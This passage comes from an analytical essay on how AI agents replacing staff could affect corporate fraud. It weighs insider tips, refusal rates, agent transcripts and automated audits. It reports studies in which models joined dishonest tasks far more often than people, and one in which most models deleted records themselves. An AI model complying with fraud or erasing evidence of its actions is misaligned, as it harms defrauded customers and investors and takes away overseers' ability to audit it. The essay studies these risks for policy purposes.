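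The counts also leave out insiders who supplied crucial evidence after outsiders had raised the alarm, as happened at Volkswagen. A company with four insiders has fewer people who could do that, and all four may be afraid of prosecution.

Agents' transcripts might replace some of this evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues had complete transcripts, so they could trace what each agent had tested, found and ignored, which is more than investigators usually get from human employees. But a company that stores its own transcripts can delete them, and in Rivasseau's experiment most of the models deleted records themselves. A copy held by the AI model's supplier or an auditor would be harder to destroy.

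The counts also omit refusals to take part, because a fraud that nobody will carry out never becomes a case. If a fraud needs five people who decide independently and comply as often as the people in the die-roll task, the chance that all five comply is 0.42⁵, or about 1 percent. For five machines at the rate Köbis and colleagues found, it is 0.93⁵, or about 70 percent. The gap would be smaller in a real company, since an organiser can approach people who seem willing and replace those who refuse. Five copies of the same model might also refuse together. But employees who refuse can stop a fraud even if they never report it, and agents that comply more often would remove some of that protection.

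### Whether automated checks could find more

Agents may also detect fraud that people miss. An internal auditor reads a sample of invoices, while an agent could read all of them. Routine checks by staff, such as internal audits and management reviews, started 38 percent of the detections in the ACFE's survey. Those detections would continue if agents took over the checks, and could become more frequent if agents did them better.

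There is some evidence that they would. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared the investment advice of seven models with that of about 1,200 people, most of them financially literate. The people endorsed 13 percent of the high-risk fraudulent investments before anyone put pressure on them. The models endorsed such investments much less often and were also less likely to hold back a warning under pressure. But advising an investor is easier than accusing an employer, because the investor wants to avoid the fraud and the adviser has nothing to hide.

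The same difference applies to fraud against a company and fraud by it. An employer wants its agents to find an embezzler and can have them report to someone the embezzler doesn't control. Better checks could easily make up for losing a few clerks who might have sent a tip. At the battery company, an agent that compared laboratory temperatures with those in customers' homes might notice the discrepancy long before the technician did. But it would send its report to the head of engineering, who could switch the agent off.

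In the four-insider examples, detection by others would have to rise from 30 to 89 percent to make up for the 36 missing insiders at the 1 percent leak rate, but only to 39 percent at the rate based on known cases. The smaller increase seems achievable if people outside the company's management run the checks. External auditors could use agents that don't give way to clients, and a regulator could require battery makers to send it temperature readings from customers' homes as well as from the laboratory.
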